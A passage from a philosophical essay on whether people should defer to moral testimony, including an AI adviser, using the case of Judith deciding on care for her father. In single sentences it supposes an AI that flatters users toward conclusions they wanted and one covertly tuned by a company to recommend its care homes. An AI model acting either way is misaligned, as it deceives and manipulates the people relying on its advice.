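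Julie's case does not help the defender of testimony much. If understanding can be inarticulate, some of it probably comes from living through things, and Sliwa criticizes Hills's account for leaving out the importance of first-personal experience. Someone who has nursed a parent through dementia may understand something about Judith's choice that she did not learn from any explanation and could not easily explain herself.

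Boyd (2019) argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can be a source of understanding when the hearer has already done much of the thinking. In Boyd's example, Sascha believes that it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because their lives are worth more than the pleasure of eating them. When he orders cuttlefish, his sister Audrey tells him that he shouldn't eat them because they are really smart. This fits into the beliefs and reasons Sascha already has, so he understands at once why he should not eat cuttlefish. Boyd calls such testimony cooperative, because the hearer's existing beliefs play a significant part in explaining and justifying what he comes to understand, whereas they play only a small part in predominantly deferential testimony.

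The obvious objection is that Audrey told Sascha a fact about cuttlefish and he inferred the moral conclusion himself. Boyd answers that she also made a moral claim, and that the speaker's word can continue to support the hearer's understanding. His other example is Sarah, who knows why it is wrong to hit her sister but has never considered that her brother suffers too. Her mother tells her that hitting him is just as wrong. Boyd thinks that if Sarah later stopped trusting her mother's moral advice, she would lose this belief and her understanding with it. He contrasts her with a logic student who proves a theorem after a hint from a professor, and who would still understand it after losing all trust in the professor.

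Sarah's case probably does not show what Boyd wants it to. Once she has noticed that her brother cries just as her sister does, she no longer needs her mother's word. If she has not noticed this, and would stop believing that hitting him was wrong as soon as she stopped trusting her mother, she may never have understood why it was wrong.

Croce's simpler explanation is that some connections are so easy to see that a hearer grasps them just by understanding the words. If a man says that he must leave Rome today because he has a wedding in London tomorrow, nearly everyone understands why he must leave. Other connections are easy only for people with the right background, so Emily's one sentence may be enough for a student who already thinks of ideas as property. The speaker does not pass on the ability to grasp the connection, but the hearer may need only the sentence from the speaker.

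None of this justifies the kind of deference that worries pessimists. Boyd quotes Andreas Mogensen's example of Danielle, who takes a friend's word that a war is unjust and on why it is. Her dependence seems no less troubling than if she had trusted him only on the verdict. Boyd agrees that this is predominantly deferential and leaves open whether such testimony is objectionable. The premise that deference does not supply understanding therefore holds for people who take both the verdict and the reasons on trust, but not for all testimony.

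### Is it better to refuse the verdict?

Even if Hills is right that understanding matters and that deference does not supply it, Judith may have no reason to ignore a reliable verdict. If she does not know whether the move is permissible, she has no understanding to lose by accepting the answer, and knowing that the move is permissible may make it easier to work out why. If she already understands why, the AI's agreement does not take that understanding away, and it may stop her from abandoning a correct view in a moment of doubt. In both cases, the value of understanding gives her a reason to seek more than the verdict, but no reason to reject it.

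Hills has a possible answer, because she thinks people should use moral understanding as well as have it. On her view, a virtuous person makes up her mind by responding to the reasons herself. If Judith already believes the verdict on the AI's word, she has made up her mind before she reflects on the reasons. But a belief that begins in deference need not stay deferential, since Judith can come to hold it for the right reasons once she sees them.

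Someone who has the answer may still not look for the reasons, and Judith, who is exhausted and has papers to sign, probably will not. The severity of this practical risk depends on the person and on how much time she has, so it is not an objection to everyone who accepts a verdict.

Hills comes close to conceding this in her later survey. She compares moral understanding with temperance. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but some people shouldn't try to do the same because they would go on to finish the bottle. Likewise, some people should develop their moral understanding by using it, perhaps with advice, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She concludes that trusting moral testimony is typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable.

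### Howell's four characters

Howell agrees that people who defer often lack understanding, but he doubts that this is the only thing wrong with them. He describes four people to test the idea.

Sam has written two excellent dissertations. One defends utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall. The other defends deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. He can explain what either theory implies about almost anything, but cannot decide between them. When he has to decide whether to take a healthy man's organs to save five others, he asks Google Morals which theory is true. It answers "utilitarianism", and he concludes that he should take the organs. If utilitarianism is true, Howell says, Sam understands why he should take them, and has Hills's six abilities as fully as anyone. Yet something still seems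 wrong with him.

Urkel is just as learned, but he has no moral intuitions, so no case ever strikes him as wrong. He asks the app whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain, and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. He works out everything else from its answers and can justify his conclusions at length. Howell thinks that Urkel also has understanding, but is seriously deficient.

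A defender of Hills could say that both men's understanding stops where they defer. If someone asked Sam why well-being should settle the matter, he could only cite the app. This seems right about Sam, since he has not resolved the arguments between the two theories. It is less convincing about Urkel, because most people cannot give a further reason why unnecessary pain is bad either. If they are better off than Urkel, it is because the badness of pain is evident to them.

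Alastair has strong intuitions and a carefully developed theory, and he can answer every objection, but a subtle philosophical mistake has led him to a false conclusion. Understanding why a claim is true requires the claim to be true, so Alastair lacks this understanding. Yet nobody would accuse him of the fault found in people who defer. Howell points out that Hills could not simply drop the requirement of truth and credit Alastair with something like understanding, because what the deferrer lacks is a grasp of why the claim is true.

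Ursula has no theories or philosophical training, and is bad at following sophisticated explanations. But she reliably does the right thing, has appropriate feelings about it, and gives others good advice. When asked for the reasons for her actions, she tends to defer to people who are better at giving them. According to Howell, she lacks four of the six abilities: following explanations, giving them, and finding the reason for a verdict in the original case and in similar ones. She is still admirable, perhaps more so than the three men.

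Ursula is the hardest case for Hills, because she resembles many good people. Hills could plausibly insist that Ursula would be better still if she could explain herself, but that does not explain why Ursula seems so much less troubling than Urkel, who can explain nearly everything. Howell bases his own account on virtue because of cases like Ursula's.

Judith could resemble any of the four. If she has always treated her father well without being able to say why, she is something like Ursula, and her silence when her brother questions her would not show that she understands nothing. If she can recite the arguments on both sides and lets the AI choose between them, she is closer to Sam.

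### An AI that explains itself

In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, Hills distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony, and it gives the student second-hand knowledge. In propagation, the teacher leads the student to see the truth for herself, so her knowledge is first-hand. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai apply the distinction to artificial moral advisors, AI systems that help people with moral questions, and call the two methods "deference" and "inspiration". In an example they adapt from Paul Grice, Rahij can let Sonja know that it is raining by telling her or by pointing at the window. She learns that it is raining either way, but she depends on his word only if he tells her.

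Propagation does not even require a sincere speaker. Rahij has a running joke with Sonja, a biologist, that she has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. An AI could similarly lead Judith to see something about her father's situation whether or not it believes anything, cares about the truth or counts as testifying. But she will ignore its output unless she thinks it is worth considering.

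An AI that explains itself at length can do much of what a good teacher does. It might remind Judith that she took away her father's car keys last year although he begged to keep driving, and that she does not regret it. If she sees that the same concern for his safety applies now, she has fitted the new conclusion into what she already believed, much as Sascha did. She could not have found this example from her own life in a book. The AI can also answer her brother's objections and invent as many similar cases as she likes, so she can practise the fourth and sixth abilities.

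It can also do all of these things in her place. If it supplies the case of the neighbour's car, the verdict on the car and the reason for the verdict, Judith has practised only following an explanation, which she may have skimmed. She could read ten pages of this and be in the same position as Danielle was with her friend, but with more to take on trust. It matters how much of the reasoning she does herself, and a long answer can easily leave her less to do. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour systems that question their users for this reason.

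The reasons given in an answer may also have little to do with why people accept it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the advice influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett treat being convinced by an AI's reasons and deferring to the AI as different forms of persuasion.

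Propagation's main advantage is that it does not need a reliable source, but this means that the learner's own judgement is the only protection against an unreliable one. A system that tends to agree with its users could lead Judith, by steps that each seem reasonable, to a false conclusion that she wanted to reach, and she would feel that she had seen the truth for herself.

### Telling repetition from grasp

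Suppose Judith explains the AI's reasoning well to her brother. He then asks whether it would make a difference if their father had put his wish in writing last spring, after his diagnosis, and she reaches for her phone to ask the AI. She could remember the explanation and even reword it, but she had not grasped it well enough to answer a new question. Rewording is therefore weak evidence of understanding, although it looks like the second of Hills's abilities.

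Judith could test herself more strictly by changing the facts and seeing whether she can tell if the verdict still holds. For example, she could ask whether the move would still be permissible if her father had only ever mislaid his glasses, or if the only home with a vacancy were two hundred miles away. If she understands the reasons, she will know that these changes matter and roughly how much. Memorising the reasons alongside the verdict wouldn't tell her which of them the verdict depends on.

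Judith could also ask the AI for a similar case without its verdict, and write down her own answer and her reason for it before looking at the AI's answer. This is a fairer test for people like Julie and Ursula, who judge better than they explain, provided they may leave the reason blank. If Judith agrees with the AI on nine cases out of ten, she has learned to predict its answers, but this amounts to judging well only if those answers are right. If she disagrees, the mistake may be the AI's.

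Another test is for Judith to ask the AI for the best case against its verdict. If she finds that case as convincing as the original argument, and returns to the verdict only because the AI gave it when she asked sincerely, she is deferring, however much she has read. She could also apply Fileva's test and ask whether her belief would survive a change in the AI's answer. Boyd's logic student would pass this test because she would still have her proof.

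She could pass every one of these tests and still be wrong about her father. Like Alastair, she would then have a well-defended view containing a mistake she cannot see.

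## What else might deference cost the person who defers?

If Ursula is a better person than Urkel even though he understands more, a lack of understanding cannot be the only problem with deference. Several philosophers look for other problems in the deferrer's character, independence or relations with other people.

### Gary and his character

Howell builds his own explanation around Gary the Googler, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust his moral intuitions. Gary lacks the patience for moral theory and fears that studying it would only make him convincing and wrong, like Alastair. So he puts every moral question to Google Morals and follows the answer. If the app is reliable, Gary acts well. He also wants true moral beliefs and is good at getting them. Howell counts this as an important virtue but still finds Gary troubling.

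Perhaps the problem with Gary is that he is not doing his job, but that explanation requires a reason why moral thinking should be everyone's job. A patient would worry about a surgeon who walked in with a textbook, even one who never misread it, because surgeons are supposed to know surgery. Yet a surgeon who doubts his competence can resign, and nobody would complain. People don't let Gary off so easily when he says that he never signed up to be a moral deliberator and wants to quit. The fact that everyone faces moral questions doesn't explain the difference, since everyone has a body and may still leave medicine to doctors.

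Howell's answer draws on a roughly Aristotelian account of virtue, on which a generous person reliably gives when she should, believes that she should, wants to, and feels good about it afterwards. These dispositions support one another, but someone who takes a belief on another person's word usually doesn't acquire the other dispositions with it. A person who learns from a good critic that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe this but still be bored by the opera and have no wish to hear it again. Similarly, Gary could learn from the app that strangers' needs matter as much as his family's without feeling or wanting anything different.

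On this account, deference can go wrong at several points. Someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad, unlike someone who has to look up the way to Boston, probably already lacks feelings and intuitions as well as a fact. When Gary then gives to a beggar because the app approves, he acts on his wish to be right and bypasses whatever generosity he has. Afterwards, the belief does little to shape his feelings, and he may not notice that the only reasons for it would undermine something else he believes. Other people may find him hard to trust because they cannot see a coherent outlook behind what he does and whom he blames.

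Judith fits this description less well. She asked about the care home because she loves her father, and the verdict came from weighing values she already had. Howell allows for such cases, since integration comes in degrees and derivative deference at least leaves a person's basic feelings in harmony with the verdict. Her case would match Howell's worry more closely if she moved her father and felt only guilt for years, because none of her feelings ever came to agree with her belief.

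One objection is that people acquire their virtues partly by deferring as children. Howell replies that parents shape their children's character more by encouraging and discouraging them than by telling them what is right. He adds that once a belief fits with a person's feelings, motives and other values, it no longer rests on anyone's word. This makes the conflict between deference and virtue partly a matter of definition, because an integrated belief no longer counts as deferred. The remaining substantive claim is plausible: beliefs that begin as someone else's verdicts tend to stay isolated from the rest of a person's character. But reflection does not guarantee integration either. For example, a reader can accept every step of Peter Singer's argument for giving most of her money to the poor and still feel no inclination to do it.

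In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp defends the related argument that relying on testimony is at odds with practical wisdom, the virtue of seeing for oneself what a situation calls for. But a wise person also knows when she can't rely on her own judgment. If Judith correctly judges that she is too tired to think clearly and that Ruth is not, asking Ruth seems practically wise, though Judith would have needed less help if she had been even wiser.

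### Acting for the right reasons

Howell finds fault with the person who defers, but does not think her actions need be any worse. Others think the actions themselves lack moral worth. Hills's argument for this depends on understanding, but the worry also has a simpler form. A person who does what an adviser approves of might seem to do the right thing for the wrong reason, like students who refrain from cheating only because they expect to be caught.

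Knutzen points out in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* that people can defer precisely because they care about getting it right. Suppose Judith asks because she is afraid of wronging her father, and acts on the answer for the same reason. It would be harsh to compare her with the students. Suppose instead that she asks to have something to show her brother. She gets the same verdict, forms the same belief and signs the same papers, but her action looks much less worthy. She deferred both times, so the difference lies in her motive for asking.

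Kant imagines a man who helps others out of sympathy until grief leaves him unmoved by their suffering. The man then helps from duty alone, and Kant thinks only these later actions have genuine moral worth. Howell can agree about the actions, and claims only that the man lacks something. Similarly, a person who defers could perform a fully worthy action but still fall short in character.

Knutzen also doubts that moral worth or virtue could be the basic objection to deference. When Kant's shopkeeper gives a boy the correct change, the action is right because it is fair to the boy. It has moral worth only if the shopkeeper is responding to that fairness, and not just protecting his trade, so its worth cannot be what makes it right. Likewise, refusing to defer can be virtuous or worthy only if there is already some reason not to defer, and a pessimist who appeals to worth or virtue still has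 to supply that reason.

### Being true to oneself

Deferring on moral questions might also make a person less authentic. Mogensen (2015), in *Moral testimony pessimism and the uncertain value of authenticity*, criticises earlier explanations of what is wrong with moral deference and offers one based on the ideal of authenticity. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, describes the reasoning behind it. Popular Western culture is full of advice to be true to yourself, and there is evidence that people regard someone's moral outlook as central to who she is. On this account, her moral beliefs should therefore come from her in a way that her beliefs about street directions need not. If Judith's father could still follow the question, he might want the decision to come from his daughter, and be hurt to learn that she had left it to a machine, even one that judged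 better than she did.

Brick tested whether this explains ordinary reactions. She asked 451 people about Eleanor, who learns from a friend that eating meat is wrong and becomes a vegetarian. In one version Eleanor simply believes her friend, and in the other she thinks it through and reaches the same conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that she was being true to herself averaged 2.50 when she deferred and 3.82 when she thought for herself. Feelings about her averaged 2.86 and 3.60, respectively. The authenticity ratings statistically accounted for about three quarters of the difference in feelings.

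A further study with 901 people added a version in which Eleanor asks how to cook meat and learns that a searing pan is best. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's warmth towards her averaged 4.94 whether she took her friend's word or looked into it herself. They thought her somewhat less true to herself when she took her friend's word, at 4.85 against 5.60, but both averages were above the midpoint. When she deferred about whether eating meat is wrong, that rating averaged 3.59, below the midpoint.

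These results fit Mogensen's explanation, but they do not show which judgement came first. Participants who disliked Eleanor's deference for some other reason may have expressed this by denying that she was true to herself. The studies also covered only one moral question and one question about cooking.

Even if authenticity explains the unease, it may not justify it. Mogensen doubts that the ideal survives scrutiny, and so takes his explanation to favour optimism. As Brick notes, much depends on what the ideal is. If being authentic means differing from other people, it is hard to see why that would be desirable in moral beliefs. If it means not passing off other people's opinions as one's own, the ideal is easy to defend, but Judith does not violate it when she tells her brother that the AI gave her the answer. If it means acting from the moral outlook that makes a person who she is, a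 defender of the ideal has to show that a moral outlook does constitute a person's identity, and that she has reason to act from it even when it is mistaken. The second claim is doubtful, because a racist is hardly better for acting on his deepest convictions.

Fileva adds that moral considerations easily override authenticity, so authenticity cannot explain why people would not always defer if that gave them the best chance of reaching the truth. In *Recovering Authenticity*, however, Brick (2022) defends a revised theory of authenticity, designed to meet objections to earlier versions, and argues that it explains what is wrong with relying on moral testimony.

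*AI as IA* (2025) considers a different way to protect authenticity. It imagines Theodore, who always has an AI adviser on his phone and always accepts its advice without hesitation. Defenders of the extended mind thesis hold that an external device can become part of a person's mind if it meets conditions such as constant availability and automatic trust. If the adviser is part of Theodore's mind, its advice is arguably his own thinking. This would not satisfy Howell, who finds it odd for an amnesiac to adopt a moral belief merely because his past self held it. Even if the mind extends this far, a belief can come from within it and still be isolated from everything the person feels and values. It would also be strange if Theodore could make his deference authentic just by deferring more often and with less thought.

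### Free to defer

The anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff set one of the strictest standards of autonomy. In *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, Nguyen (2010) finds two requirements in Wolff's work. An autonomous person makes her own laws, so she may do what someone tells her, but never because he told her. She must also see the grounds of her obligations for herself. She may learn about them as a mathematician learns from a colleague, by following a proof, but not as people learn from an explorer, by accepting his account of places they cannot see. Judith violates both requirements if she moves her father just because the AI said she may.

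Nguyen tries to identify what is wrong with obedience by comparing two followers. A soldier carries out orders without asking whether they are permissible. A driver in an unfamiliar town follows a friend's car to a restaurant, turning whenever the friend turns. Neither knows the reason for each step. But if the friend runs a red light, the driver has to decide whether to do the same, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that he was only following. The soldier is trying to give up responsibility for such decisions. Nguyen therefore says that the soldier obeys, while the driver accepts guidance, because he still judges for himself whether to do what his friend does.

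It isn't obvious which of them Judith resembles. She would refuse if the AI told her to leave her father at the door of the home without a word, so she has not stopped judging altogether. But she has no judgement of her own on the question she asked. Nguyen would see no threat to her autonomy if she had reached a conclusion first and used the AI's answer to check it, like a student who compares her finished homework with a classmate's.

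Julia Driver's version of the objection, as Fileva presents it, is that deference seems inappropriate because it is incompatible with autonomy. Fileva develops it by distinguishing autonomy in belief from autonomy in action. An army private who follows an order he thinks wrong compromises his autonomy in action but keeps his own moral opinion. Judith acts as she thinks best, but she did not work out her opinion herself. A defender of this version could object directly to her lack of autonomy in belief, or argue that a person whose beliefs come from elsewhere is not fully in control of her actions either.

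Howell asks which of the deferrer's actions is supposed to lack autonomy. Judith freely chose to consult the AI and to believe it, and she remained free to act on her belief or ignore it. Everyone depends on things outside themselves, as she did, so if such dependence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that deference makes a person unfree, but it does not answer Wolff. He agrees that people can choose to give up their autonomy, and gives the example of a man who decides to obey commands without trying to determine whether they are good. Judith's choice to defer shows only that she gave up her autonomy voluntarily, so Wolff has to explain why it was worth keeping. A patient who lets her doctor choose a drug also gives up working something out for herself, and hardly anyone thinks less of her for it. Fileva concludes that an autonomy account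 cannot explain the asymmetry unless it gives a reason why thinking for oneself should matter more in morality than in medicine.

The worry about autonomy is strongest when the adviser has purposes of its own. Howell notes that when someone deliberately misleads a person who defers, we tend to shift much of the blame to the deceiver, because the person who defers has become a tool. If a company that owned care homes had tuned the AI to recommend them, the company would be using Judith as a tool. That would be a serious wrong, but an honest adviser would not be doing this to her.

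### A part in a shared task

Fileva rejects the accounts based on virtue and autonomy, as well as those based on understanding and affect. She argues against each mainly by looking for people who lack what that account is based on, but who nobody thinks have formed their moral beliefs improperly.

Several of her cases involve intuition. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and spares five, but wrong to push a man in front of it for the same result. They struggle to explain the difference, yet few philosophers tell them to stop relying on their intuitions. So a lack of understanding cannot be what is wrong with deference. A lack of direct autonomy cannot be the problem either, since people who trust an intuition they cannot explain are in effect deferring to it.

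The affect account, which Enoch suggests and Guy Fletcher defends, requires a moral judgement to come with fitting emotions. A man who takes a friend's word that a war is unjust may be outraged that it is unjust, but cannot be outraged by the particular things that make it so. Fileva answers that a person can properly judge that a calamity in a distant country is terrible without feeling distraught. As for virtue, she accepts that a perfectly wise person would not form a belief by deferring, but adds that such a person would not trust a gut feeling either, and people generally allow that.

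This last argument doesn't weaken Howell's position much. He claims only that the deferrer is less than ideal, and he can say the same of someone with nothing but gut feelings. He can also say that gut feelings trouble people less because, unlike a verdict from Google Morals, they come from the person's own character.

Fileva thinks the four accounts fail because they all consider the believer alone. People, at least in the West, expect every adult without a serious impairment to help the community find out what is right. She calls this collective moral governance and compares it to taking part in political life. Each person owes the others her intuitions as well as her arguments, since even a remark that a conclusion seems counterintuitive is some evidence against it. To keep everyone's judgement in use, people discourage each other from saying things like "I believe the war is just because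 Beth told me". They do not do this in physics, because they do not think consulting everyone would help settle questions about particles.

On this account, refusing to defer is not enough. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the disguised king tells two of his soldiers that his cause is just. Williams replies that they don't know that, and Bates adds that they shouldn't try to find out, since their obedience would clear them of blame if the cause were wrong. They accept the king's orders but not his moral opinion, and form no opinion of their own. Fileva thinks that they too are failing to do their part, which is to judge the war and object if they find it unjust. Judith would also fail to do her part, on this account, if she ignored the AI's verdict and then gave the question no more thought.

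Fileva acknowledges that some religious and traditional societies expect people to consult a holy book or their elders. The conservative philosopher John Kekes defends moral authorities by analogy with medical ones. Fileva replies that pressing adults to defer may be incompatible with their dignity. Her example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's wisdom for decades. The employer turned out to be misguided, and Stevens reflects that he cannot even say he made his own mistakes. Fileva also argues that widespread deference makes a community less likely to find the truth, because the authority may be a bad person, and even a very wise authority will miss some perspectives.

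Whether she is right about the truth depends on how many people are judging. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of getting it right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, so they would do worse if they all adopted the answer of one adviser who is right 90% of the time. With only eleven such people, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and the adviser is the better guide. Independent judgement therefore helps when many people exercise it, make different mistakes and pool their conclusions. That is a fair description of public argument about war or the treatment of animals, but it fits Judith's decision less well because nobody will vote on it.

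### How long a belief rests on another's word

Knutzen is concerned with both the community and the individual, and pays more attention than the others to time. If someone learns from a friend how far arctic foxes roam, she can go on believing it on the friend's word for twenty years without anyone minding. If she learns from the friend that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong, it is slightly troubling if she believes it on those grounds today, and much worse if she still has no other grounds in twenty years. The friend's word may be just as good evidence as it ever was, but she has failed to make the belief her own.

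Knutzen explains this by an ideal of moral agency, which gives competent adults a standing reason to think for themselves without always outweighing the reasons to defer. The ideal rests on four values:

- **Justifying oneself to others.** Tammy is a vegetarian because she trusts Sam. If someone challenges her, she can probably come up with arguments about animals, but they are not why she believes what she does.
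- **Correcting a community's norms.** People who think separately bring more minds and more varied ideas to a problem. When they copy one another, a mistake can spread through the whole group.
- **Taking part in morality as an insider.** Knutzen imagines an institution that makes people hop on one foot at bus stops and shuns those who refuse. Its members could follow and enforce the rule with no idea what it was for. Moral norms are different in that people can usually find out why they hold, and since the penalties for breaking them can be severe, it is better if they do.
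- **Reasoning well.** People work through moral questions with something like a mental map. A deferred verdict marks a spot on the map without showing how it connects to anything else, so it gives little help with the next question.

Knutzen prefers these values to understanding because understanding is hard to achieve. If understanding were the main reason against deferring, people with less education or ability would have less reason to think for themselves, since they would be less likely to achieve it. Someone who reasons her way to a false conclusion, as Alastair did, can still justify it to others, add an independent view and practise her reasoning.

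One might object that independent thinkers are just as useful in science, where nobody minds deference. Knutzen grants that the contrast between science and morality is not absolute, but thinks that most people cannot contribute much to physics, whereas ordinary adults use moral concepts every day and can help improve their community's moral views. This seems right about the concepts. It is less clear for moral questions that depend on difficult facts, such as how a dying patient experiences thirst, but deference on those questions is mostly empirical, and no one objected to empirical deference.

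On this account, how much a person loses by deferring is a matter of degree. The loss is small if Judith defers once, under pressure, and thinks the question over when things are calmer. It is greater if she has the time and ability to reflect and never does. Knutzen also considers the time and effort that reflecting takes, so the reason against deferring is weaker for someone nursing a parent than for someone on holiday. When a decision is urgent and a mistake would be grave, these concerns can override that reason entirely.

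In other cases, Knutzen thinks people may accept some risk of error to exercise their own judgement. They do not have to defer to a better judge on every question, just as a mother does not have to give up her children because someone else would raise them slightly better. The comparison is not quite fair, because children usually gain something from being with their own parents. It is much less certain that Judith's father gains anything when she insists on relying on her own judgement, and he is the one who suffers if she is wrong.

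### Single acts, habits and communities

Judith's single act of deference has a few drawbacks. She cannot give her brother the reasons behind her belief, the belief may not fit with what she feels, and, if authenticity matters, it is not fully hers. These drawbacks disappear if she comes to see why the move was permissible, so that her belief no longer depends on the verdict, but she may have signed the papers before then. Even if she has, her action can still have moral worth, provided she asked out of concern for her father.

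Other harms arise only when a person defers repeatedly. Deferring once doesn't stop Judith from becoming wiser or leave her with a poor moral map. Stevens's regret makes sense after decades of trust, but it would be absurd after one piece of bad advice. Covaci (2019) argues in *Against Moral Deference* that philosophers should therefore stop examining isolated cases. She thinks recurrent deference is bad, other things being equal, because it replaces practical deliberation, or working out what to do, and a person who seldom deliberates neither uses nor develops her ability to do so. She extends this to some non-moral deference, such as always asking others which job to take or whom to marry. Gary is the clearest moral case. Whether people who consult AI systems lose moral skills is a further, empirical question.

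How much a person defers matters less here than how much deliberation it replaces. A person who asks an AI about one hard case a month and argues with her family about the rest may lose nothing. Someone who asks less often only because she seldom notices moral questions is already worse off.

How much a community loses through deference doesn't depend simply on how much each person loses. If Gary is the only person in town who defers, he may lose a lot while his neighbours go on debating as before. But suppose a million people each ask the same AI system, once in their lives, whether they may move a parent into care against the parent's earlier wish, and all of them accept its answer. None of them has a habit of deferring, and each can still deliberate about everything else. On that question, though, the community now has one judgement where it might have had a million, and if that judgement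 is mistaken, few people will have thought about the question enough to notice.

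## When is refusing to defer the worse choice?

A person who refuses to defer keeps her independence, but she may make a mistake that deferring to a better judge would have prevented, and other people often suffer for such mistakes. The best-known defence of moral deference starts from this risk.

### Enoch's argument from risk

Enoch tells a story about himself. Whenever war breaks out in the Middle East, the Israeli public rallies round the flag, and for the first days or weeks he tends to think the war is justified. Later he becomes much more critical of it and is ashamed of his earlier view. His colleague Alon makes the same criticisms from the first day. When another war starts, Enoch studies the facts and concludes that his country is broadly in the right, but Alon tells him the war is wrong. Enoch imagines having the deciding vote on whether to fund it.

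He thinks he should believe Alon and vote against the war. His argument, which he summarises in *Moral Deference*, goes roughly like this:

1. Other things being equal, people ought to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly.
2. Someone who follows a better moral judge runs less risk of acting wrongly than someone who follows her own judgement.
3. So people sometimes ought to defer, and it can even be admirable of them to do so.

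The first premise extends a familiar rule about factual uncertainty. A hunter who can't tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a hiker shouldn't shoot, even if it turns out to have been a deer. Enoch's uncertainty is moral, but the same care seems appropriate. If he votes for the war on his own judgement, he exposes the people it may kill to a greater risk of being wronged than necessary.

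Enoch stipulates that Alon has no factual information that Enoch lacks, so this is not empirical deference. One could object that Alon merely has a cooler head, and that Enoch is using him to predict what Enoch himself will think in a few weeks. This is a fair description of the example, since Enoch knows that Alon was right about earlier wars only because Enoch later came to agree with him. But on the day of the vote, Enoch still has to act on Alon's word against his own judgment, which is all the deference his argument needs. He does have to know that Alon is the better judge, and this is harder to know about a stranger or an AI system.

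The duty to minimise risk applies most directly to what people do, while pessimists worry mainly about what people believe. A pessimist could tell Enoch to vote against the war but stay undecided about whether it is wrong. Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, also separate belief from action. In their example, a nonbinary person tells a restaurant owner that a mermaid or an alien on the sign for an all-gender bathroom is harmful. They argue that the owner ought to believe this unless something overrides that duty, and that an owner who doesn't believe it may still have to take the sign down. Many pessimists could agree, since the nonbinary person knows more than the owner about what it is like to live with such signs.

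Minimising risk can also mean ignoring a verdict that is probably true. Suppose Eleanor's friend had told her that eating meat is permissible, and Eleanor was 90% sure that her friend was right. She would have a 10% chance of acting wrongly if she ate meat, and hardly any if she gave it up. Judith has no such safe option, because she may wrong her father either by moving him or by keeping him at home, where he could be badly hurt.

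### Why a duty can still seem suspect

Enoch thinks deference remains fishy even when it is a duty, and he explains this with the affect account, which says that a moral judgement should come with fitting emotions. He takes these emotions to be de re, meaning they are about the particular things that make an act wrong, such as the deaths of civilians. A wish to avoid whatever turns out to be wrong is only de dicto. According to Fileva, he adds that people do not expect fitting emotions to accompany non-moral beliefs, which would explain why deference on non-moral matters seems less suspect.

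On this account, the unease should extend to all opaque evidence, which indicates that an act is wrong without showing why. This seems right. If a buzzer reliably sounded whenever someone was about to do wrong, it would be strange to rely on it for one's moral beliefs, even though no other person is involved. An explanation based only on a person's relations with her adviser would not cover this case.

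Enoch can therefore admit that he lacks something when he votes as Alon advises, but he would not gain it by voting for the war. His anger at the war would have to come from seeing what is wrong with it, and in the first week he does not see that, whichever way he votes.

### Counting the mistakes

The first premise holds only when other things are equal, and a pessimist will say they are not, because judging for oneself has a value of its own. Suppose Judith faces a hundred yes-or-no moral questions over several years. She would answer 75% correctly on her own, her adviser would answer 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. She would make about 25 mistakes by relying on herself and about 10 by always deferring. The value of judging for herself would have to outweigh those 15 or so extra mistakes.

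They would disagree on about 30 of the hundred questions. On average, the adviser would be right on 22.5 of these (75%) and Judith on the other 7.5. Deferring would therefore save her from 22.5 mistakes and lead her into 7.5 new ones, so she would make 15 fewer mistakes overall. This result does not depend on the assumption of independence. If the adviser only ever went wrong where Judith did too, they would disagree on just 15 questions, and the adviser would be right on all of them, so deferring would still spare her 15 mistakes.

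Let *H* be the harm done by an average mistake, and let *V* be the value of Judith's deciding one question for herself, measured on the same scale. If she decides all hundred questions herself, she gains 100*V* and causes 15*H* more harm. This is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than 0.15*H*. In other words, she has to think that deciding six or seven questions for herself is worth one extra mistake.

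She could also think through every question first and defer only when the adviser disagrees. She would then give up her own verdict on 30 questions instead of a hundred, and would still avoid 15 mistakes on balance. Standing by her own view in those 30 cases would be justified only if *V* were greater than 0.5*H*. This policy keeps most of what pessimists care about, since she still deliberates and usually acts on her own conclusion, but it makes refusing to defer when the adviser disagrees much harder to defend.

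Whether *V* is large enough depends on the stakes. It may well be large enough when Judith is deciding whether to tell a neighbour what she really thinks of his singing, but that is hard to believe when Enoch is voting on a war. The severity of each side's mistakes matters too. If the adviser's ten mistakes each did three times as much harm as one of Judith's, they would do more harm in total than her 25, and she should rely on herself. The sums also leave out the effect of thousands of people consulting the same adviser and so making the same ten mistakes.

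It also matters who bears the harm. If Judith insists on choosing her own pension and chooses badly, she is the one harmed. But if she makes the wrong decision about the care home, most of the harm falls on her father, and it would be hard to justify this to him by saying that she had wanted to use her own judgement. A pessimist might answer that her judging for herself is also valuable to others. Her father may want the decision to come from her, and other people benefit if she can explain her choices and help to correct the community's mistakes. These are good reasons to set *V* above zero, but they seem unlikely to outweigh a serious injury.

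### Asking for advice

People ask a friend for advice because they suspect that the friend would judge better, even though they don't do sums like these first. Sliwa builds her defence of moral testimony on such cases. In one of them, Tom and Sara are planning their wedding. Sara's parents have offered to pay for less than half of it, and the couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's wealthier parents to contribute more. They know that his parents would be happy to pay, so their question is about fairness rather than anyone's reaction. But they would otherwise have to cover the rest themselves or have a cheaper wedding, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain from the answer.

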